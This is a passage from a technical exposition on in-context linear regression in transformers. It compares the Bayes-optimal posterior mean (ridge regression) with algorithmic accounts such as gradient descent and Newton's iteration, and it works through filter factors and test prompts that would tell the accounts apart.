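# Tests that separate Bayesian from algorithmic accounts of in-context regression

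## The regression task, the Bayes-optimal answer and the candidate algorithms

In-context learning is a trained neural network's ability to handle a new task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. The large language model GPT-3 made this ability widely known. Given a few French words and their English translations, it could translate the next French word. In-context learning is hard to study in language because nobody can write down the distribution of text the model trained on, so nobody can compute an ideal predictor's answers. Linear regression avoids this problem. Researchers can generate as many small regression problems as they like, train a transformer (the type of network behind GPT-3) to predict labels in them, and compare its outputs with known answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the same reason for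 using linear regression.

On the Bayesian account, the trained network outputs the posterior prediction, which is the average label given the examples in the prompt and the distribution of problems used in training. On the algorithmic account, it runs a procedure on the examples, such as least squares, gradient descent or Newton's method. The two accounts imply nearly the same outputs on ordinary training prompts, which causes most of the difficulty in the subject.

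### The task

In-context regression means predicting the label of a query input from example input-label pairs in the prompt, with the model's weights fixed. For each prompt, the experimenter draws a new weight vector w from N(0, τ²I), a Gaussian centred at zero with variance τ² in each of d coordinates. The experimenter then draws inputs x₁, x₂, …, usually from N(0, I), and computes the labels yᵢ = wᵀxᵢ + εᵢ, with noise εᵢ from N(0, σ²). The model receives n input-label pairs and the query input, but not w, and outputs a number as its prediction of the query's label.

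A task here is one regression problem with its own w. The training distribution is the joint distribution of tasks, inputs, noise and context lengths, and its support is the set of prompts it can produce.

The standard configuration comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022). The paper sets d = 20, τ = 1 and σ = 0, so the labels carry no noise. Its network is a GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers, 8 attention heads, 256-dimensional embeddings and 9.5 million parameters. The network starts from random weights and is never trained on text. Because no position in this architecture can use later ones, a single pass yields a prediction after zero pairs, one pair, two pairs and so on. The training loss averages the squared error over all these predictions.

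Training runs for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each. A curriculum speeds up early training. The first prompts hold 11 pairs, with inputs in a five-dimensional subspace. Every 2,000 steps, the dimension grows by one and the length by two, up to 20 dimensions and 41 pairs. The prompts therefore reach full size after about 30,000 steps, and the longest context has 40 pairs before the query.

Each training prompt uses a new weight vector, so the network is trained on about 32 million of them. It is therefore reasonable to treat the training prior as the continuous Gaussian rather than a list of memorised vectors. Garg and colleagues tested for memorisation and found that even the best-fitting of the 32 million vectors would leave an error of about 0.2, compared with less than 0.001 for their network given 40 pairs.

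Other groups changed important details. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) worked mostly with d = 8 and added label noise in some experiments. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) used ten pairs in ten dimensions, drew inputs uniformly between −1 and 1, and scored only the final query. They also put each input and its label into a single token (one position in the sequence), whereas Garg and colleagues used two.

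### Why squared error favours the posterior mean

Fix a context D and a query x. For any prediction ŷ,

E[(y − ŷ)² | x, D] = Var(y | x, D) + (E[y | x, D] − ŷ)².

No predictor can reduce the variance term. The other term is zero exactly when ŷ = E[y | x, D], the posterior mean of the label. Because this holds for every prompt, the posterior mean also minimises the training loss, which is the average over prompts. It is therefore the Bayes-optimal predictor. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, call it the posterior mean estimator and define it for prompts whose underlying function lies in the support of the training distribution, an important restriction that is easy to miss.

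The identity also implies that a network's loss minus the Bayes-optimal loss equals the mean squared gap between the network's outputs and the Bayes-optimal ones. Akyürek and colleagues call this kind of gap between two predictors the squared prediction difference.

With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the posterior mean has a closed form. Stack the example inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of w is proportional to

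exp(−‖y − Xw‖² / 2σ²) · exp(−‖w‖² / 2τ²).

Take the negative logarithm and multiply by 2σ². Up to a constant, this gives

‖y − Xw‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖².

The expression is quadratic in w, so the posterior is Gaussian and its mean sits at the minimum. Setting the derivative to zero gives (XᵀX + λI)w = Xᵀy, and therefore

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, with λ = σ²/τ².

The noise on the query label has mean zero, so the predicted label is ŵᵀx. The estimator ŵ is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on the squared norm of the weights. Here λ is the variance of the label noise divided by the variance of the prior, both of which the experimenter chose. The weights are therefore shrunk more towards zero when the labels are noisier and less when the prior is wider.

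As σ goes to zero, the penalty disappears and ridge regression turns into ordinary least squares (OLS), the weight vector that minimises squared error on the examples:

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁺Xᵀy.

The ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts XᵀX along the directions that the examples cover and returns zero along the rest. When n < d, many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly, and this formula selects the one with the smallest norm. This is the Bayesian choice because noiseless examples give no information about w outside the span of their inputs, so the estimate there stays at the prior mean of zero. With ten noiseless pairs in twenty dimensions, even the ideal predictor leaves half of the query label's variance unexplained.

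### The candidate procedures

OLS and ridge regression each specify an answer, which many different computations can produce. When the prior and noise are Gaussian, ridge regression with the right λ gives the Bayesian answer, so saying that a transformer "does ridge regression" does not contradict the Bayesian account. The alternatives to that account are procedures that stop before reaching this answer, or that reach it through recognisable intermediate stages.

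**Gradient descent** starts from w₀ = 0 and moves down the squared error on the examples:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + ηXᵀ(y − Xwₖ).

Here η is the step size. (Some papers divide the loss by n, which only rescales η.) The first step gives w₁ = ηXᵀy, a sum of the inputs weighted by their labels. With η = 1/n, this is the "averaging estimator" that Garg and colleagues used as a weak baseline. After k steps, the coefficient along an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue s has reached a fraction 1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ of its OLS value. This fraction is called the filter factor. The coefficient converges slowly when s is small, so the number of steps to reach error ε grows like κ log(1/ε), where the condition number κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

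An online version goes through the pairs in order, updating w using only the current pair. With step size 1/‖xᵢ‖², each update fits that pair exactly but may worsen the fit to earlier ones.

**Preconditioned gradient descent** multiplies each step by a matrix:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + (1/n)AₖXᵀ(y − Xwₖ).

In this literature, Aₖ is learned in training and does not change with the prompt. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) derives the best matrix for a single step on noiseless data with w drawn from N(0, I). Along a principal direction in which the inputs have variance c, this matrix divides the step by (1 + 1/n)c + T/n, where T is the total input variance. The matrix approaches the inverse of the input covariance as the context grows, and the 1/n terms act as a regulariser when the context is short. If the inputs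 have unit variance in every direction, the matrix is the identity multiplied by n/(n + d + 1), which is about 0.66 for 40 pairs in 20 dimensions. Knowledge of the training distribution can therefore enter an algorithm through its constants, without an explicit prior.

Von Oswald and colleagues added a variant, GD++, that also replaces each input x with (I − γXᵀX)x between steps. For a suitable γ, this shrinks the inputs along high-variance directions and evens out the eigenvalues. In their five-layer networks, η and γ can differ by layer, so there are ten parameters to fit.

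**Newton's iteration** goes after the inverse of S = XᵀX directly. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, write it as

M₀ = αS, Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ, wₖ = MₖXᵀy.

Multiplying out shows that I − Mₖ₊₁S = (I − MₖS)², so every step squares the remaining error. If 90% of a coefficient is missing at the start, six Newton steps leave 0.9⁶⁴, about 0.1%. Gradient descent that leaves 90% after its first step needs 64 steps to reach the same error. Newton's step count grows like log κ + log log(1/ε), which is exponentially fewer steps than gradient descent needs. Fu and colleagues set α = 2/‖SSᵀ‖, the edge of the permitted range, where the error along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is −1, which squares to 1 and never shrinks. Any smaller positive α works. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context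 Newton's Method?* (2024) describes a family of such iterations that raise the error to the third or a higher power at each step.

Newton's iteration as written converges to OLS. With S + λI in place of S, it converges to ridge regression. Akyürek and colleagues point out that the Sherman–Morrison formula also gives the ridge solution exactly. The computation starts with B = I/λ and, for each new input x, subtracts BxxᵀB/(1 + xᵀBx) from B. After the last example, B equals (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, without any matrix inversion.

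### One gradient step in one attention layer

Linear attention omits the softmax, the normalising function in standard attention, so a layer's output is a polynomial in its inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues gave explicit weights with which one such layer performs one step of gradient descent. Each context token holds a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the query token holds (x, 0). The layer computes a score between the query token and each context token, multiplies each context token's value by its score, and adds the results to the query token. The key and query matrices keep only the input part of each token, so the score is xᵢᵀx. The value matrix keeps only the label, multiplied by −η, where η is the step size. The query token's label slot then holds −η Σ yᵢxᵢᵀx, which equals −w₁ᵀx, where w₁ is the weight vector after one gradient step. Flipping the sign gives the prediction. The same layer also changes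 each context token's label slot from yᵢ to the residual yᵢ − w₁ᵀxᵢ. A second layer with the same weights uses these residuals to perform the second step of gradient descent, so K layers perform K steps. Inserting a matrix A between key and query makes the steps preconditioned.

Akyürek and colleagues constructed a gradient step for the standard architecture, with softmax and feed-forward layers. It chains simple operations (copy, multiply, divide, apply an affine map), and a step on one example takes a constant number of layers and a hidden size proportional to d. Their Sherman–Morrison update needs a hidden size proportional to d². Both constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, as von Oswald and colleagues note about the longer construction.

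### Three claims

Papers on this subject speak of transformers "performing Bayesian inference" or "implementing gradient descent". Behind such phrases stand three different claims:

- (a) The model's outputs are Bayes-optimal on the training distribution.
- (b) The model applies the posterior formula of its training prior to every prompt, wherever the prompt comes from.
- (c) The model executes a named procedure step by step.

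Authors easily shift from one of these claims to another. Panwar and colleagues write that "high-capacity transformers perform Bayesian inference", but much of their evidence is that the transformer's outputs match the Bayesian predictor's on prompts from the training mixture, which bears on (a). They also examine departures from the Bayesian predictor on unfamiliar function classes, so they treat (b) as open. Von Oswald and colleagues explicitly state (c) as a hypothesis, so they compare weights as well as outputs.

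The neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis help to keep the claims separate. The computational level describes what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution is. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to solve it, and the implementation level describes how the hardware performs those steps. The course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* repeat Marr's example of a cash register. The theory of addition, with rules such as commutativity, belongs to the computational level. Adding the least significant digits first and carrying belongs to the algorithmic level, and wires and transistors belong to the implementation level. The computational and algorithmic descriptions are compatible, because carrying digits is how the register adds.

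Claims (a) and (c) relate in the same way. A deep network could produce Bayes-optimal outputs by running a named procedure, Newton's iteration on XᵀX + λI, until it converges. Akyürek and colleagues use Marr's terms to separate the two claims, assigning their comparison of outputs to the computational level and searching the network's hidden states for evidence about the algorithmic level. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) warns against conflating the two levels by assuming that a process applies Bayes' rule because its behaviour fits Bayesian inference.

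Claim (c) can also hold where (a) fails. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) studies a single layer of linear attention trained on noisy regression with standard Gaussian inputs. It shows that the training loss equals a constant plus the expected squared distance between the layer's effective weight vector and the ridge solution, so training moves the layer towards the Bayesian answer. The layer cannot reach it, because ridge regression needs a matrix inverse and the layer can only form low-degree polynomials of the inputs. The loss is lowest when the layer takes one gradient step, with a step size that brings the result as close as possible to ridge regression on average. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) shows that, from a suitable random start, gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit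 of tiny steps) reaches the global minimum of the loss for such a layer.

Marr and Poggio remark in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* that the problem determines the computation, while the algorithm depends on both the problem and the available mechanisms. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that a Bayesian model stays useful when a system only approximates it, because the system's deviations from the model show which behaviour needs an explanation at another level, such as that of the algorithm.

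The three claims differ in what they predict for prompts outside the support. In a minimal case, each prompt contains one one-dimensional example, inputs are always +1 or −1, and σ² = τ² = 1. The posterior formula gives ŵ = xy/(x² + 1), which equals xy/2 for these inputs. One gradient step with η = ½ also gives xy/2. The two rules agree on every prompt that training can produce, so a network that follows either one satisfies (a) perfectly. For the example x = 2, y = 4, which training cannot produce, the posterior formula gives 1.6 and the gradient step gives 4. Claim (a) allows any value here, because this prompt never contributes to the training loss. Claim (b) predicts 1.6, because the formula accepts any X and y. Claim (c), for this procedure and step size, predicts 4.

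Sometimes (b) is not fully defined. In the noiseless set-up of Garg and colleagues, no weight vector fits all the pairs in a prompt with 40 noisy labels in 20 dimensions, so the prompt has probability zero and the posterior is undefined. The natural fix is to let σ shrink to zero in the ridge formula, which yields OLS on all 40 pairs. But a rule that solves for w from the first 20 pairs and ignores the rest would also be optimal in training, and it would do far worse on the noisy prompt.

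Gaussian inputs and Gaussian noise can in principle produce any prompt of the trained lengths, so almost no prompt of those lengths lies outside the support of the training distribution. Rare prompts carry almost no weight in the loss, however, so for a real network (a) constrains the answers on typical prompts but hardly at all on rare ones. For example, if a network's loss exceeds the Bayes-optimal loss by 0.001, its mean squared gap from the Bayes-optimal answer could still be as large as 1,000 on a class of prompts that makes up one millionth of the training distribution.

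Claim (c) has its own weakness, because "gradient descent" names a family of algorithms. Until someone fixes the number of steps, the step sizes and the preconditioner, the claim predicts little about a new prompt, and someone who tunes them afterwards can match many networks. A small experiment from November 2026 illustrates the problem. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) trained a tiny transformer on regression with one input variable and found a test error of 0.000058. Four steps of gradient descent with η = 0.5 do about as well, yet by the known construction the network looks too small to carry out four steps. Its design was meant to approximate the closed-form least-squares solution, and a companion paper, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), shows how such a network can do so by using layer normalisation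 (a standard rescaling of activations) in place of the division.

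## Where the predictions differ and where they cannot

A test can separate two accounts only on prompts where their predictions differ. For linear regression, researchers can find those prompts on paper before training a network, because most of the candidate predictors share a structure. Each shrinks the OLS estimate by different amounts in different directions.

### Filter factors

Let v be a unit eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue s. Then s = Σ(vᵀxᵢ)², the sum of the squared components of the example inputs along v. The examples provide much information about w along v when s is large, little when s is small, and none when s = 0.

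Along v, all the estimators use the same number, b = vᵀXᵀy. OLS divides it by s, and ridge regression divides it by s + λ. Ridge regression therefore keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the OLS coefficient, called the filter factor.

For gradient descent, every step multiplies the remaining distance to the OLS value b/s by 1 − ηs. Newton's iteration instead squares the missing fraction at every step, and its starting matrix αXᵀX leaves 1 − αs² missing. The four filter factors are:

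- OLS: 1
- Ridge regression: s/(s + λ)
- k-step gradient descent: 1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ
- k-step Newton's iteration: 1 − (1 − αs²)^(2ᵏ)

Along an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue s, ridge regression, gradient descent and an unfinished Newton iteration each keep only a fraction of the least-squares solution. These fractions are close to s/λ, kηs and 2ᵏαs² respectively, where λ is the ridge penalty, k is the number of steps, η is the step size and α sets the scale of Newton's starting point. Halving s therefore roughly halves the fraction for ridge regression and gradient descent, but quarters it for Newton.

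### A worked example

For a prompt whose inputs span two directions, with eigenvalues 10 and 1, and with σ² = τ² = 1, the Bayes-optimal penalty is λ = 1. Ridge regression with this penalty keeps 0.909 of the OLS coefficient along the first eigenvector and 0.500 along the second. Fourteen steps of gradient descent with η = 0.05 keep 0.9999 and 0.512.

Suppose both OLS coefficients equal 1. For a unit-length query along the second eigenvector, the two predictions differ by 0.012, which a trained network's own error could easily hide. Along the first eigenvector, they differ by 0.091. The direction with more data gives the clearer test because gradient descent has converged there, while ridge regression still shrinks the coefficient by 9%.

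This difference barely shows up in the usual summary measures. Averaged over tasks and noise, the squared error of the estimated weight vector is 0.591 for ridge regression and 0.600 for gradient descent, which is 1.6% higher. Fu and colleagues compare algorithms by the cosine similarity of their implied weight vectors, which can be recovered from each algorithm's predictions on many queries. In this example, the similarity between ridge regression and gradient descent is 0.9996. Cosine similarity also does not depend on overall scale, so it cannot detect a predictor that shrinks every coefficient by the same fraction.

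Newton's iteration can match gradient descent here too. Six steps with α = 0.011 keep 1.000 and 0.507. Contexts with other eigenvalues bring out the difference, if every procedure keeps its constants:

| Eigenvalue s | Ridge, λ = 1 | Gradient descent, 14 steps, η = 0.05 | Newton, 6 steps, α = 0.011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.9999 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.897 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.512 | 0.507 |
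| 0.3 | 0.231 | 0.191 | 0.061 |

If the step sizes can be chosen freely, two steps of gradient descent, of sizes 0.10265 and 0.4428, reproduce ridge regression exactly at both of the original eigenvalues, so the two methods make the same prediction for every query in that context. At s = 3, the same two steps give 1.227 times the OLS coefficient, while ridge regression gives 0.750 times. A deep network may well have a different step size in each layer, so a single context is weak evidence about which family of procedures it belongs to. A convincing test fixes the constants on some contexts and then checks the predictions on contexts with different eigenvalues.

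### How close early stopping comes to ridge regression

Statisticians knew of this resemblance before anyone trained transformers on regression. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) compared ridge regression with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. With the squared error averaged over the n examples, they matched a stopping time t with a ridge penalty of 1/t. If u is t times an eigenvalue of XᵀX/n, the corresponding filter factor is 1 − e⁻ᵘ for gradient flow and u/(1 + u) for ridge regression.

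The main result follows from two inequalities. Gradient flow shrinks the true coefficient less than ridge regression does, because e⁻ᵘ ≤ 1/(1 + u). It fits more of the label noise, but at most 1.2985 times as much, because 1 − e⁻ᵘ never exceeds 1.2985 u/(1 + u). Squaring 1.2985 gives 1.69, so the expected squared error of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of the matching ridge estimator at every stopping time. When both are tuned optimally under a prior with equal variance in all directions, the bound falls to 1.22.

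In simulations, the two errors were much closer than the bounds guarantee. With 500 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the lowest error of gradient flow was only 0.4% above that of ridge regression. Yet under the matching t = 1/λ, the individual filter factors differ by up to 0.20, at u ≈ 2.5. An experimenter who compares only errors could easily miss a difference that comparing predictions would reveal.

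Ali and colleagues also prove that early stopping is exactly equivalent to a penalised problem, although the penalty is not the same in every direction. In the notation used so far, k steps of gradient descent with ηs < 1 amount to ridge regression with a separate penalty

λ(s) = s / ((1 − ηs)⁻ᵏ − 1)

along each eigenvector. In the worked example, the 14 steps correspond to a penalty of 0.0006 along the first eigenvector and 0.95 along the second. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) recovers such penalties from finished weights. It takes a linear model after 500 steps of gradient descent and estimates a diagonal matrix of penalties, and the penalised solution reproduces the early-stopped weights. It also reduces the penalties to a single number and follows that number from step to step. Such a summary exists for any predictor that shrinks, so finding an implied ridge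 penalty for a transformer is no evidence that the transformer does ridge regression. The evidence has to come from the same penalty fitting every direction and every context.

Early-stopped gradient descent is also the posterior mean under some prior, because a penalty of λ(s) corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance σ²/λ(s) along each eigenvector. In the example, this prior has a variance of about 1,640 along the first eigenvector and 1.05 along the second. It depends on the inputs in the prompt, whereas the experimenter draws w independently of the inputs. Calling a network "Bayesian under some prior" therefore excludes very little. Tests can refute the more specific claim that the network applies the posterior formula of its *training* prior.

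*Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (Stark and Steinberger, 2025) assumes a prior with equal variance in every direction and queries that vary in every direction. Under these assumptions, early-stopped, unpenalised gradient descent with a constant step size has a strictly higher expected error than ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty λ whenever XᵀX has two different positive eigenvalues. If all the positive eigenvalues equal s, a single step with η = 1/(s + λ) gives exactly the ridge answer, so no query can separate the two. This is always the case for a prompt with one example, although the required step size depends on the norm of the input vector.

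Long contexts with standard Gaussian inputs come close to the same situation. As Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) note in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, XᵀX is then roughly n times the identity matrix, and with τ = 1 the ridge solution is the OLS solution multiplied by n/(n + σ²). This approximation improves slowly as n grows. In 20 dimensions, random matrix theory gives eigenvalues from roughly 3 to 117 for 40 pairs, a spread wide enough for a test, and from roughly 1,600 to 2,400 for 2,000 pairs.

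Which estimator has the lower error also depends on the task. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares the estimators on each fixed weight vector instead of averaging over a prior. With a suitable stopping time, gradient descent's error is always within a constant factor of ridge regression's. On some problems, ridge regression's error is larger by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size, even with the best penalty. Ridge regression can still be optimal on average, because such problems can be rare under the prior. In the worked example, gradient descent has the lower error along the first eigenvector when the true weight there exceeds 1.45 in absolute value, which happens in about 15% of tasks. A network that beats ridge regression on tasks with large weights in well-covered directions would therefore resemble gradient descent, even if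 its average error is close to Bayes-optimal.

No prompt can separate procedures that end at the same formula, because their final outputs are the same. Stark and Steinberger show that gradient descent on the penalised loss converges to the ridge solution, and that with the optimal penalty and a small enough step its expected error falls at every iteration. Without the penalty, the error typically falls and then rises as the fit picks up noise. Newton's iteration on XᵀX + λI and the Sherman–Morrison updates also end at the ridge solution. These procedures differ only in their intermediate stages, so an experimenter would have to look inside the network or vary its depth to tell them apart.

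### Changing the label noise

Suppose an experimenter trains a network on labels with noise variance σ² and then tests it on noisier labels. For OLS, ridge regression with a fixed λ, gradient descent with fixed steps and Newton's iteration, the estimated weight vector is y multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the inputs. The extra noise changes the estimate but not the filter factors, so none of these procedures shrinks more in response. The Bayes-optimal predictor doesn't either if the noise variance was fixed during training, because its formula uses the training σ².

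The procedures differ in how much label noise affects their weight estimates. Each unit of noise variance adds Σf²/s to the squared error of the weight vector, where f is the filter factor. In the worked example, this sum is 1.10 for OLS, 0.33 for ridge regression and 0.36 for early-stopped gradient descent. Noisier labels therefore make OLS easy to distinguish from ridge regression, but barely help to tell ridge regression from early-stopped gradient descent.

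When the noise level varies between training prompts, the Bayes-optimal predictor infers the noise from the prompt and averages the ridge solutions for the possible noise levels, giving more weight to the levels that fit the labels better. Panwar and colleagues derive the general form for mixtures of task families. The weights depend on the prompt, so the prediction is no longer linear in the labels. Multiplying all the labels by three tests for this, because a procedure with a fixed penalty triples its prediction, while a predictor that infers the noise level generally does not.

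The algorithmic account can also explain noise inference. Vladymyrov and colleagues show that a layer of linear attention can multiply every label by 1 + ωΣyᵢ², with ω learned in training. If ω is negative, the layer shrinks the labels more when they are larger, which imitates the stronger shrinkage that noisier data require. Two layers can be enough for a problem with two possible noise levels and very long contexts. The GD++ variant lacks this term, and in their experiments it learned, in effect, a single noise level for all prompts. Evidence that a network adapts to noise therefore rules out procedures with fixed constants, but not iterative procedures with an adaptive rescaling step.

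### Changing the context length

The Bayes-optimal predictor uses a ridge penalty of λ = σ²/τ² when the squared error is summed over the examples, regardless of how many there are. Gradient descent on the *averaged* squared error, with a fixed step size and number of steps, implies a ridge penalty on the summed error that grows in proportion to the number of examples n. Stopping at time t is roughly equivalent to a penalty of 1/t on the averaged error, or n/t on the summed error.

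With standard Gaussian inputs and a long context, every eigenvalue of XᵀX is close to n, the number of examples. The filter factor for ridge regression is then about n/(n + λ), which approaches 1 as n grows. For k steps of gradient descent with step size ε on the averaged error, it is about 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, regardless of n. With k fixed, gradient descent therefore never recovers part of the true weight vector, and its error levels off above zero.

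*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* gives this floor exactly for one layer of linear attention. For a layer that training on N noiseless pairs has brought to its optimum, the paper derives the prediction on a context of M pairs:

ŷ = xᵀΓ⁻¹ (1/M)Σyᵢxᵢ, with Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr Λ/N) I,

where Λ is the covariance of the inputs and tr Λ their total variance. Γ⁻¹ is the one-step preconditioner that Ahn and colleagues derived, and it depends on the training length N even when M is very large. With standard Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions and N = 40, the prediction therefore approaches 0.66 wᵀx, and about 12% of the label variance remains as error after any number of examples. The Bayes-optimal predictor has no error left after 20.

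If the steps act on the *summed* error instead, longer contexts cause a worse failure. Gradient descent diverges when ηs exceeds 2, so for η = 0.05 it diverges when an eigenvalue is above 40. At s = 50, the 14 steps of the worked example would multiply the OLS coefficient by −291. Whether a network sums or averages over its context depends on how its attention layers normalise their scores, so the experimenter needs to determine this before deriving a prediction. Newton's iteration avoids both failures if it computes α from the prompt, as in Fu and colleagues' formula.

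Training a new network for every context length would hide the growing penalty for a fixed step size, because training could then fit the step size to each length. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) trained deep linear attention on 32-dimensional problems with various context lengths. The final losses agreed well with a theory of L steps of gradient descent, one per layer, with the best learning rate for each combination of depth and context length. An informative test would instead train a network at one length and evaluate the same weights at another. Garg and colleagues' training loss covers every length up to 40 pairs, so their networks could have learned a different step size for each. The prediction of a growing penalty therefore applies to those networks only in contexts longer than 40 pairs.

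### Linearity in the query

If the true function is linear, the posterior mean of the query's label is E[wᵀx | D] = E[w | D]ᵀx, which is linear in the query x. This holds for every prior on w, including discrete priors and mixtures, as long as the query gives no information about w. OLS, gradient descent and Newton's iteration also predict by multiplying a weight vector by the query. So if a network's prediction doesn't double when the query doubles, the network matches none of the candidates.

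Some architectures always pass a test of whether predictions are linear in the query. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that a stack of linear attention layers, in which tokens attend only to the examples, makes predictions that are linear in the query whatever its weights. Passing the test is therefore evidence only when the network could have made nonlinear predictions, as networks with softmax attention and feed-forward layers can.

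How well an implied weight vector describes the network also depends on how linear its answers are in the query. To compute the vector, Fu and colleagues hold the context fixed, draw many more than d queries from the input distribution, and fit a linear function to the network's answers. The error of this fit measures how nonlinear the answers are for queries from that distribution. If the error is large, comparing the implied weight vector with the weights from ridge regression or gradient descent covers only part of the network's behaviour.

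### Changing the prior

Suppose that the weights in w are correlated across tasks, with mean μ and covariance C. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, give the Bayes-optimal weight vector:

ŵ = (XᵀX/σ² + C⁻¹)⁻¹(Xᵀy/σ² + C⁻¹μ).

With μ = 0 and C = τ²I, the formula gives the ridge solution. With correlated weights, it can make a prediction that plain gradient descent cannot. For example, if two weights have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, the noise variance is 1, and the only example is x = (1, 0) with y = 1, the formula gives ŵ = (0.5, 0.4). The predicted label for the query (0, 1), which is orthogonal to that example, is 0.4, because a positive first weight makes a positive second weight more likely.

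Gradient descent from zero adds up multiples of the example inputs, so its weight vector stays in their span and it predicts 0 for this query after any number of steps. OLS and ordinary ridge regression also predict 0. Preconditioning with the prior covariance removes the difference, since one step of size 0.5 gives 0.5 · (1, 0.8) = (0.5, 0.4), which is exactly the Bayesian answer.

This works in general because we can change variables to w = C^½u, where u has independent components of equal variance, and replace each input x by C^½x. Plain gradient descent on u is then the same as gradient descent on w with the preconditioner C, so the two accounts' predictions again differ only as those of early stopping and ridge regression do. (A nonzero prior mean can be handled similarly. With no examples, the Bayes-optimal prediction is μᵀx, and gradient descent gives the same prediction if it starts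 at μ.) A nonzero label for an orthogonal query therefore rules out plain gradient descent, but the network could be either applying a posterior formula or running gradient descent with a preconditioner that contains the correlations.

Correlated *inputs* produce the opposite pattern. If the prior on w is isotropic, with equal variance in every direction, the Bayes-optimal predictor gives 0 for an orthogonal query. The optimal single layer of linear attention performs gradient descent preconditioned by the matrix Γ⁻¹, which has non-zero off-diagonal entries when the inputs are correlated. For two inputs of variance 1 with correlation 0.8 and training on 10 pairs, this layer predicts −0.96 for the query (0, 1) after seeing the example x = (1, 0), y = 1. Plain gradient descent also predicts 0, so in this case an orthogonal query can separate preconditioned gradient descent, but not plain gradient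 descent, from the posterior mean.

A general sensitivity to the training prior is much weaker evidence of Bayesian inference. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified linear attention layer trained on tasks with one covariance and tested on tasks with another. One part of the layer's error depends on how well the two covariances align. Training on a greater variety of tasks reduces the error when they align well and can increase it when they align badly. The layer stores information about the training tasks in a fixed matrix and does not infer a posterior from the prompt. A transformer that does better on tasks resembling its training tasks could likewise be using stored information without inferring a posterior.

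Training on only a few tasks makes the Bayesian prediction more distinctive. If training used M weight vectors w₁, …, w_M with equal frequency, the posterior mean is an average of these vectors, with wⱼ weighted in proportion to exp(−‖y − Xwⱼ‖²/2σ²). This average is nonlinear in the labels and always lies in the convex hull of the training vectors. None of the least-squares procedures has either property, even with a fixed preconditioner.

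Reordering the examples does not change the result of the posterior mean, OLS, gradient descent on the whole context or Newton's iteration, but it can change the result of online gradient descent. Suppose the examples are x = (1, 0), y = 1 and then x = (1, 1), y = 0. Starting from zero weights, an online procedure that fits each pair exactly ends at the weights (0.5, −0.5). In the reverse order, it ends at (1, 0).

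### The most revealing query

Once the context is fixed, each rival predicts with a fixed weight vector, so the predictions of two rivals on a query x differ by δᵀx, where δ is the difference between their weight vectors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this gap is largest among queries of a given length when x points along δ.

Choosing a query along δ raises the squared gap d-fold on average. A standard Gaussian query has a typical length of √d and an expected squared gap of ‖δ‖², while a query of length √d along δ has a squared gap of d‖δ‖². In the 20-dimensional set-up of Garg and colleagues, the gain is 20-fold. For inputs with covariance Λ, the best direction among equally typical queries is Λδ, and the gain is again d-fold.

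In the worked example, δ is about (0.091, 0.012), so the query that best separates the predictions lies nearly along the first eigenvector. The experimenter can also enlarge δ by choosing context labels that give a large OLS coefficient in a direction where the filter factors differ. For ridge regression and gradient flow, the filter factors differ most at u ≈ 2.5.

Vision researchers have used the same idea where no formula for the best stimulus exists. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) tested which of several neural networks best predicts how people recognise images. The networks agreed on nearly all ordinary images, so the researchers adjusted the pixels of an image until, for example, one network classified it as a 7 and another as a 3. They then showed such images to 30 people. Any answer counts against at least one of the two networks, and the method needs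 no correct label. For many pairs of networks, people's answers agreed with neither.

That outcome is possible in regression as well, because the most revealing query has an ordinary length but an unusual direction relative to the context. In 20 dimensions, fewer than one random query in ten billion has a squared cosine above 0.9 with a given δ. Training almost never includes such a combination of context and query, so the training loss hardly constrains the network's prediction for it. A clear match with one rival would be strong evidence, since the match would hold even on prompts where training did not enforce it. If neither rival matches, the network may follow one of them only roughly, and only on typical prompts.

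### Manipulations and pairs of rivals

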